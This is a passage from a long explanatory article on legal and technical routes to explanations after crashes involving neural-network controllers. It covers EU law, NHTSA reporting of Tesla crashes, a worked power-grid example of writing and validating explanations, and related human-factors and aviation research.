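A pedestrian may still be able to get a record, because Article 15 also gives people access to the personal data that a company holds about them, whether or not any automated decision took place. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated a credit profile that a company had generated itself as personal data. By analogy, a pedestrian could ask for the footage that shows her, and perhaps for the labels and predicted paths that the software attached to her. She can get this data only if the company still has it and can identify her in it, and the company can object that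 disclosure would harm other people's rights. The GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died, so after a fatal crash the family would need a right under national law.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act contains a right to explanation that doesn't require personal data. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a web page based on the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must explain to affected people, clearly and in a way that means something to them, what part the system played in reaching a decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

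Article 86 mentions health and safety, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, "with the exception of systems listed under point 2 thereof". Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which are the Annex III uses most likely to involve a neural network controller. If a network managing a junction's traffic lights sent two streams of cars into each other, the people injured could not use Article 86 to ask why.

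Cars are not in Annex III. The Act classifies AI in regulated products, including lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft, through Annex I. Article 86 does not extend to Annex I, so the right to explanation doesn't cover a product's controller just because it is safety-critical. For cars and aircraft, the Act also leaves most of its technical requirements to the laws on those products. Even without these exclusions, the article's wording would fit a car poorly, because it describes a deployer who takes a decision based on a system's output, whereas the output of a car's braking controller goes straight to the brakes.

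Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc therefore sees Article 86 as mainly valuable in cases the GDPR does not cover, such as systems that use no personal data and decisions made partly by a person. Many controllers would use no personal data, but the exclusions take most of them out of Article 86's scope.

The starting date of the right to explanation in Article 86 depends on amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from these duties, and the Commission's page marks no amendment to it, so on a literal reading the right has applied since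 2 August 2026, its original starting date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponement appears to cover the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It is safer to assume that people can't rely on the right before 2 December 2027.

From that date, the Act's other duties will apply to Annex III systems, including those under point 2. Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Article 13 requires instructions that help the deployer interpret the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people supervise, override and stop the system. The operator of a traffic-control network would therefore have records and instructions that an injured driver has no direct right to see. AlgoSoc suggests that people in this position could ask a national court for a system's technical documentation,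 logs and instructions.

### Evidence and presumptions in EU product liability

A product liability claim is based on the harm, so an injured person doesn't have to show that the car made a decision about her. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*.

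A car sold in November 2026 will therefore stay under the old rules, even if it crashes in 2030. There could be an early dispute over whether a major software update can bring an older car under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product much like a new one.

According to the European Parliament's summary, the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. As under the GDPR, secrecy can restrict who sees the evidence, but it does not automatically entitle the company to withhold it.

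The directive also allows a court to presume part of the case. The National Law Review lists three situations in which it presumes a defect:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety requirements.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage.

A fourth presumption is meant for complex products. If the defect or its causal link to the damage would be excessively difficult to prove, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

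Suppose a car sold in 2027 stops in an empty motorway lane, a lorry hits it, and the car's driver is injured. Footage from another vehicle shows no obstacle ahead, which should make her claim against the manufacturer plausible. If the manufacturer withholds its logs after a court order, the court presumes a defect. If it discloses everything and no expert can explain why the network braked, she can rely on the presumption for complex products, or argue that stopping there was an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer might rebut either argument by showing that she pressed the brake. If it can't, it may have to pay even though nobody has found out what went wrong.

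This result allocates risk sensibly, because the manufacturer chose the network and controls the evidence. It also makes a controller that nobody can explain more expensive to defend in court. But some manufacturers may pay for crashes that their products didn't cause, since it is also difficult to prove that a network worked properly. Others may decide that paying one claim costs less than revealing a fault in every car of the same model.

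### Crash reports in the United States

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects crash reports directly from companies. Its current reporting rules, set out in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

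A company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing, and companies report many less serious crashes monthly. Companies can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

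NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that each report takes two hours of staff time: an hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer systems manager. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and can ask for more information when it investigates. The form includes a written narrative of the crash, but the order doesn't require the company to find out why the software acted as it did or to report near misses.

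NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can claim three fields as confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was within the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA sees the full text and can reject a claim. It says that federal law prevents it from giving confidential information to third parties, including state governments. The order gives an injured person no way to request the withheld text.

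Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) supported continuing the reports but objected to these redactions, because the narrative can show researchers and the public how a crash happened. Other commenters asked for independent checks of what companies report. NHTSA kept the order unchanged in May 2026. It argued that such checks would delay reports and add to the burden on companies, and that it already consults police reports, news coverage and complaints. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

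### Tesla's redacted reports

On the evening of 6 October 2025, a lorry hit a Tesla Model 3 that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. The Tesla's 43-year-old driver died, and the Florida Highway Patrol said it didn't know why the car had stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the crash to one of Tesla's reports by city, vehicle, month and time. Tesla had withheld three fields in that report, as it does in 99.9% of its reports, according to Electrek.

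Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes a similar death in Mesa, Arizona. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*, citing Electrek's findings, reports that Tesla's filings for September 2026 included a third case, in which a car hit an overturned lorry near Naples, Florida, and three people died. UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* describes a fourth case, in New Jersey.

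| Crash | Main facts in the public report | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interstate 4, Florida, October 2025 | Engaged, 0 mph | Whether the software braked for nothing or held the car still after the driver fell ill |
| Mesa, Arizona, October 2025 | Engaged, 0 mph | Why the car was stationary |
| Naples, Florida, May 2026 | Engaged, 71 mph | Whether the software detected the lorry, and whether anyone braked |
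| Vineland, New Jersey, August 2026 | Engaged, 37 mph | Whether the driver took over before the car left the road |

A system reported as "engaged" may not have been driving at the moment of impact, because NHTSA's definition covers any system that was active at any point in the last 30 seconds, or that someone tried to switch on. At 71 mph a car travels about 950 metres in 30 seconds, so the driver could have taken over long before the impact. Electrek warns that the reported speeds for New Jersey and Naples could come from an earlier moment, so they may not be exact. NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* cautions that the data may be incomplete or unverified.

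The Naples report appeared more than three months after the crash, although Tesla filed it as a five-day report. The dates alone don't prove a violation, because the deadline runs from the day the company learns of a crash. According to UA.News, Electrek counted 264 Tesla reports in September, its highest monthly total. This doesn't show that the system became more dangerous, because NHTSA doesn't collect the distance driven. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches in November from the continuing search for fatal cases.

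Electrek argues that Tesla's data would explain why the car stopped on Interstate 4. The data could probably show whether the driver or the software stopped the car, through a log of the brake pedal and the software's commands. If the software did, finding out why would require re-running the exact software version on the camera images. Even an unredacted crash narrative might not include the reason, because companies write the first version within days of learning about a crash, perhaps before anyone has investigated it.

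But this doesn't justify withholding the whole narrative. It could at least state who was controlling the car, and publishing the software version would let researchers check whether similar crashes cluster in one release. A narrative might reveal design details to competitors, but under the order companies can already redact individual passages and must keep their claims narrow.

Access to a car's data can change what appears to have caused a crash. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving engaged left the road in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing someone inside. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), published 26 days later, reports that data from the car indicated that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph. A public report with the usual redactions might have seemed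 to point to the software, because the system was engaged. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

Police may not get the same access to data. After a fatal crash in Missouri, Electrek asked whether investigators had received Tesla's raw data or only the company's interpretation of it. An outside expert would need the raw data to check that interpretation.

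Secrecy of this kind exists in Europe too. The Dutch vehicle regulator approved Tesla's supervised driving system in April 2026 and sealed its own safety review at the company's request, according to Popa. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is unlikely to require disclosure of that review, because it concerns a person's access to information about the use of her own data.

### Suing for the evidence

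In the United States, an injured person or a victim's family can obtain much more information by suing the manufacturer. Once a claim is plausible enough to proceed, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side demand any information that is relevant, not privileged and proportionate to the needs of the case. State courts, which also hear many crash cases, have broadly similar rules. The claimant can request sensor data, logs, source code and test results, send the company written questions, and question its representative under oath.

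Trade secrecy alone doesn't normally excuse a company from disclosing relevant evidence, though a judge can restrict who sees it. If a company deliberately destroys electronic data to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the data was unfavourable to the company. Many US states let a jury infer that a product was defective if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, which resembles the EU presumption for obvious malfunctions.

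Discovery, the process in which each side of a lawsuit can require the other to hand over evidence, can give an expert everything needed to re-run the controller. But the claimant usually has to pay the expert, and the company generally has to produce only what it already has. Most civil cases settle before trial, often on confidential terms, so an expert could find the cause of a crash and be unable to tell anyone outside the case, including other owners of the same model of car.

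### A reason, a record or compensation

| Route | Who can use it | What it obtains | Main limit after a crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR right to an explanation | A living person subject to an automated decision | A reason | Braking probably doesn't count as such a decision |
| GDPR right of access | A living person whose data the company holds | A record | It covers only data about her |
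| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on an Annex III system | A reason | It excludes road traffic, utilities and products such as cars |
| EU product liability | An injured person or a victim's family | A record and compensation, sometimes without a reason | It covers only products from after 9 December 2026 |
| NHTSA crash reports | NHTSA, with a redacted version for the public | A brief record | Companies can withhold the narrative |
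| US civil discovery | The parties to a lawsuit | A detailed record, and possibly compensation | It is expensive and often confidential |
| NTSB investigation | Nobody can demand one | A record, and usually a probable cause | The NTSB investigates few road crashes |

Laws that grant a right to an explanation mostly don't cover physical accidents, and the laws that do cover them provide records or money instead. For someone with medical bills, compensation without an explanation may be the best available outcome, since she doesn't have to wait for engineers to understand the network. It does much less to protect the next person the same model of car might hit, because a manufacturer can pay without finding the fault, and a regulator can't order the right repair until someone identifies the fault.

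The EU directive on compensation could also help injured people get an explanation. Under Article 9, a court can require a manufacturer to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. The preamble adds that evidence can include new documents that the manufacturer creates by compiling or classifying what it already has. A court could therefore ask for a second-by-second timeline like the one from Tempe instead of accepting raw logs. The directive doesn't clearly let a court order the manufacturer to re-run its network with a suspected cause removed, because that would go beyond reorganizing existing evidence.

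## Writing an explanation and checking that it is adequate

Whether a court orders an explanation or a company volunteers one, someone has to write it, and someone should then check that it is true and that its readers can use it. A hypothetical power cut illustrates how both tasks might be done.

### A district loses power

An island's electricity grid runs at 50 Hz. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down under the extra load and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, the generators shut down to avoid damage and the whole island loses power. To prevent this, grid operators disconnect some customers first. On this island, the safety layer is a set of relays that follow a fixed rule and start disconnecting districts at 49.0 Hz. A neural network can disconnect a district before the frequency falls that far. Ten times a second, it receives the frequency and its rate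 of change, the demand in each district, and a status signal for the island's large battery.

| Time | Frequency | Event in the logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18:42:07.0 | 50.00 Hz | A 60 MW power station fails |
| 18:42:09.0 | 49.50 Hz | The network commands the disconnection of Harbour, a district using 40 MW |
| 18:42:09.1 | 49.48 Hz | Harbour's circuit breaker opens |
| 18:42:10.0 | 49.40 Hz | The battery starts supplying 20 MW and the fall stops |
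| 19:29 | 50.00 Hz | An operator reconnects Harbour |

The speed of the fall depends on the missing power P and the energy E stored in the spinning generators:

rate of fall = 50 × P / (2E)

With E at 6,000 megawatt-seconds, losing 60 MW lowers the frequency by 0.25 Hz per second. If nothing had responded, the frequency would have reached the relays' limit four seconds after the failure.

When the network acted, the battery's status read "unavailable", but that signal had stopped updating at 18:24 and the battery had been ready since 18:31. The battery detects a sudden fall by itself and starts three seconds later, so it helped anyway.

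### Four versions for four readers

The versions below label each group of statements "recorded", "inferred" or "unknown". "Recorded" means that a log or document contains the information. "Inferred" means that someone worked it out. The result of any re-run counts as inferred because a re-run is a new computation. "Unknown" means that nobody has found the answer.

The control-room operator gets a message a few seconds after the disconnection:

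> The network disconnected Harbour (40 MW). Frequency is steady at 49.4 Hz. The battery is supplying 20 MW, but its status reads "unavailable" (recorded). The status is probably out of date, so the battery should be checked before reconnecting (inferred). There is no tested reason for the disconnection yet (unknown).

The engineer's version takes a day or two:

> At 18:42:09.0, network version 4.2 issued a command to disconnect the Harbour district. The battery-status input read "unavailable" and was 18 minutes old. The battery's log shows it was ready from 18:31 (recorded). Re-running the network on the logged inputs gives the same command. When only the status is changed to "available", the network disconnects nothing, so the old status caused the command. In the re-run, Harbour scored 0.71 and Quay, a district with similar demand, scored 0.69 (inferred). We have not found what produced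 this difference (unknown). We propose giving the network the age of each status and retraining it with old statuses included.

The investigator needs to know whether it could happen again, and who could have prevented it:

> The network commanded the disconnection. The relays did not act and no operator gave a command. The network does not receive the age of a status, and the developer's simulator always supplied current statuses (recorded). With a correct status, the network would not have disconnected Harbour. In a simulation without the disconnection, the battery stops the frequency from falling below 49.25 Hz, which is above the relays' limit, so the power cut was probably unnecessary (inferred). We do not know why the status stopped updating, or whether old statuses contributed to earlier power cuts (unknown).

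The resident gets a letter:

> Your power was off from 18:42 to 19:29. A power station had failed, and our automatic control system disconnected Harbour (recorded). The system was using an out-of-date report that a large battery was unavailable. With a correct report, it would probably have left your power on (inferred). We do not know why it disconnected Harbour and not another district with similar demand (unknown). We had never tested the system with out-of-date reports, and we should have.

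| | Operator | Engineer | Investigator | Resident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Component that acted | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Old battery status | As a warning | As a tested cause | As a tested cause | In plain words |
| Software version and scores | Omitted | Kept | Omitted | Omitted |
| Whether the cut was necessary | Omitted | Omitted | Kept | Only by implication |
| Gap in the testing | Omitted | Omitted | Kept | Kept |
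| Why Harbour and not Quay | Omitted | Unknown | Omitted | Unknown |
| What to do next | Kept | Kept | Omitted | Omitted |

The operator's version gives no cause because nobody had tested one yet. The resident's version keeps the open question about Harbour, though it is embarrassing, because "why us?" is probably the first thing people there will ask. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), distinguishes outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in a particular decision, from process-based ones, which cover how an organisation governed the system during design and deployment. The letter includes both kinds, and its admission about testing is process-based. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't entitle the resident to either kind, because it excludes safety components in the electricity supply.

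A press officer might want to add that the system disconnected Harbour "to save the island from a blackout", but the evidence does not support this. The simulation suggests that the island was not about to lose power, and nobody has found anything in the network that corresponds to that purpose. The claim sounds right and describes why the company installed the network, so it could easily contribute to unjustified trust. McDermid and colleagues warn that interpretations which look more rigorous or complete than they are have this effect.

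### Checking the component, then predicting fresh cases

The company should first check that the explanation is about the component that caused the power cut. The network's command came 0.1 seconds before the breaker opened, the frequency never reached the relays' limit, and the control room's log contains no manual command, so the network caused it. If the breaker had opened before the command, the engineer would have spent two days explaining the actions of a network that hadn't caused the power cut.

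The next check is whether the explanation predicts what the network does in cases that nobody used to write it. Suppose the engineer turns it into a rule: the network disconnects a district once the frequency is down to 49.5 Hz, if it is falling faster than 0.2 Hz per second and the battery's status reads "unavailable". A colleague who has not seen the network's actions applies the rule to 200 replays of other frequency drops, and is right in 188. That is 94%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

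1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 200) = 0.033

or about 3 points either way. The network disconnected nothing in 162 of the replays, so someone who always guessed "no disconnection" would have scored 81%. The rule is clearly better than that, with 12 errors instead of 38. The margin assumes that the replays are independent, though. Two hundred moments from the same five storms would contain much less information.

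An expert on power grids might predict well without an explanation, so a second colleague should make the same predictions without seeing the rule. The user study of the Concept-Wrapper Network included a similar comparison, with information about speed and steering in place of the concepts.

Like a surrogate's fidelity, the overall score does not show where the 12 errors are. If the rule was right in 159 of the 162 replays without a disconnection and in 29 of the 38 with one, its accuracy on disconnections is only 76%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Disconnections are the cases people ask about, and they would be far rarer in ordinary operation than in this sample.

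The cases that matter most for this explanation, those with an out-of-date status, are rarer still. If only four of the 200 replays contain one, the rule could be right in all four and still have a true success rate below 50% for such cases. The company should therefore add more replays with out-of-date statuses. If the rule is right in 50 out of 50 of these, its success rate for such cases is probably above 94%. The company should report these results separately, because a sample that includes the extra replays no longer reflects how often out-of-date statuses occur.

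### Changing the cause, then trying the text on readers

Like a surrogate, a rule can predict the network's actions well for the wrong reason. If the network disconnects districts when the battery's signal fails, and the signal usually fails in storms, the rule "The network disconnects districts in storms" might score almost as highly as the true explanation. The engineer therefore has to test the rule by changing only the stated cause, as in the tests of heat maps.

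Suppose the engineer takes another 40 replays in which the network disconnected a district while the battery's status was "unavailable". Changing the status to "available" prevents the disconnection in 33 of them. As a control, the engineer changes the status of a small backup battery instead, which prevents it in one. In the seven replays where changing the large battery's status didn't prevent the disconnection, the missing power is more than that battery can supply, and the network disconnects a district whatever the battery's status. The explanation still holds, but it needs an extra clause about large failures. The engineer should also let each changed run continue for several seconds, in case the change only delays the disconnection.

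The company should test the text on readers last, because a false explanation can pass this test as easily as a true one. Operators could work through simulated power cuts, some with the message and some without. The company would measure how long they take and whether they check the battery before reconnecting anyone. Some of the cuts should include a battery that has failed, so that the message's inference is wrong. An operator who follows it anyway trusts the message too much. For a handover, McDermid and colleagues describe the purpose of an explanation as understanding the request well enough to take effective control, which is a stricter standard than whether operators liked the message.

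The company could test the letter by asking a few residents to describe in their own words what went wrong and what remains unknown. If several say the battery was broken, the letter needs rewriting.

### Experiments with drivers, passengers and air traffic controllers

Most experiments on people have used driving simulators. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) tested 64 drivers in a simulated car that sometimes braked automatically, and varied the spoken message played just before it braked. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and liked the message more. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings, so the message people prefer may not be the one that makes them safest.

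The timing of an explanation also affects trust. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) gave 32 people simulated drives with no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, or a chance to approve the action after hearing the explanation. People trusted the car more when the explanation came before the action. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ measurably, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a small effect.

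Explanations given after the event seem to have less effect. In *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) gave some drivers the reason for a takeover request after they had taken over. These drivers felt they understood the system better, but they did not trust or accept it measurably more. This may still be a good result, because an explanation should help people judge a system, and higher trust is an improvement only if it is warranted.

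More recent work has looked at explanations that are wrong or that reveal errors. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people simulated drives in which the explanations sometimes contained mistakes. The mistakes lowered people's comfort in relying on the car, their satisfaction with the explanations, and their ratings of the car's driving, although the driving was identical. Wrong explanations can therefore make people distrust a controller that is working properly.

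*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 39 passengers in a simulator. Specific explanations made them feel safer when the car's perception system made few errors. When it made more, specific explanations revealed the errors and passengers became more anxious, which was at least partly justified. Vague explanations that hid the errors also made passengers feel less safe. A company that judged its explanations by passengers' comfort would have a reason to hide perception errors when passengers might need to know about them.

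Detailed explanations can also make people worse at catching mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using a model that estimates flat prices. People who could see a simple model's workings predicted its outputs better, but they were less able to notice and correct its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants were not supervising a machine in real time, so the result may not apply to a control room, but it is a good reason to include wrong outputs in any test of an explanation.

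Many of these studies rely on ratings. *When2Talk* (2026), which studies when an in-car agent should speak unprompted, uses a seven-point agreement scale for most of its questions. Ratings are useful for comparing how messages feel to people, but someone who rates their trust in a system 7 out of 7 could be badly mistaken in trusting it. To detect unwarranted trust, researchers have to vary whether the system is right and check whether people rely on it less when it is wrong.

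A message that appears only with an alarm is no use when a system fails without raising one. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) covers such silent failures in driving systems, and interfaces that help drivers anticipate what comes next. Air traffic control has an example of a display that works continuously. Project Bluebird is developing software agents that propose clearances, the instructions that controllers give to pilots. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) examines how controllers judge ways of making two of these agents transparent. One agent follows rules and the other, Falcon, uses optimisation. Falcon's display shows its plan for an aircraft as lines, marks other relevant aircraft, and lists current and recent clearances in order. A controller can disagree with the plan before the agent's proposal takes effect.

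The island's network acted two seconds after the power station failed, so no operator could have used an explanation beforehand. But the battery's status had been out of date for 18 minutes. A permanent display of the age of each status would have given the operator time to respond, without anyone having to interpret the network.

### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has probably gone further than any other safety regulator in setting out what explanations should achieve. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) reports that EASA distinguishes three kinds of explanation, for the system's developers, for the people who use it in operation, and for those who govern and maintain it afterwards. These audiences match the engineer, the operator and, roughly, the investigator in the grid case, but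 they don't include the resident or a passenger on the aircraft.

The detailed guidance for pilots and air traffic controllers is in a concept paper of March 2024. In it, EASA asks developers to match an explanation's level of detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and to choose its timing with the urgency of the situation in mind. The guidance also covers validity. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies it to AI agents in a simulation of UK airspace, describes three requirements:

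- Logs must be complete, contain the information needed to identify deviations, and be easy to retrieve.
- The user must get relevant information, for example about the system's goals. The agents can provide this by displaying their plans in the format that controllers already use.
- The explanations must be valid.

To check validity, the framework relies on people assessing the agents' planning in the simulator, which seems too weak by itself. An experienced human controller can judge whether a plan is sensible and clearly presented, which is roughly whether it is plausible, but this doesn't establish that the plan is faithful. Developers can easily check part of its faithfulness by counting how often the agent does what its displayed plan showed. Any reasons the agent gives would need the same test as the battery status.

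EASA has since started to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it describes as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) quotes its aim of systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, so pilots and controllers can't yet rely on any of it as binding law.

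The latest version of the concept paper is Proposed Issue 03, on which EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is present, no operator can read an explanation during the flight, so the versions for developers and investigators become more important.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states as a general principle that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context". It also warns that users may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The principle is sensible, but it leaves the meaning of "fit" to the developer, who could formally satisfy it with an explanation that nobody has tested for faithfulness.

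### Whether testing matters more than explanation

Some people think this effort would be better spent on testing. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues this about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and rightly, because they had good evidence that it worked. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, add that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions, and recommend thorough validation as a more direct way to make systems safe. The argument also applies to controllers. A few hundred simulated power failures with randomly delayed signals would have revealed the island network's fault before anyone in Harbour lost power, without anyone having to look inside the network.

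That is true, but somebody had to think of delaying the signals. The developer's simulator always supplied current statuses, so even a million tests in it would have missed the fault. The developer learned which test to add from the explanation of the power cut. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite a related concern about machine learning in cars, that a model's measured error rate may not be a reliable estimate. They argue that explanations can contribute to safety analysis as well as to public trust.

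Testing also takes a very long time when failures are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. A carmaker may update its network every few weeks, whereas aspirin stays the same while doctors collect evidence about it. It is unclear how much of the evidence from earlier versions applies to the new one.

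A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular context. In ordinary software, developers trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that cover it. In *Explainability First!*, Markus Borg (2019) asks what they should trace a requirement to when a neural network implements it. They could point to the weights, the architecture or particular training examples, but nobody knows which of these an assessor should accept. The standard for safety-critical software in cars relies on techniques such as code review, which don't apply directly to a network. Borg concludes that developers must find ways to explain why such systems are safe before anyone can certify them.

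This is less opposed to the argument for testing than the title suggests. A developer might explain why a system is safe using test results, a proof about its worst behaviour or a safety layer with simple rules, without giving a reason for each action. On the island, the relays limit the damage if the network fails to act, whatever the reason. But they don't stop the network from disconnecting people unnecessarily, so the developer would still need evidence about that.

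A certifier who has to choose between spending on tests and spending on explanations should usually put tests first, since an untested explanation is weak evidence of safety. ISO/IEC (2025), a technical specification, covers how to evaluate explanations and how they contribute to verification and validation. After an accident the priorities are different, because the investigator knows that the tests missed something and has to find out what before the company can test for it.
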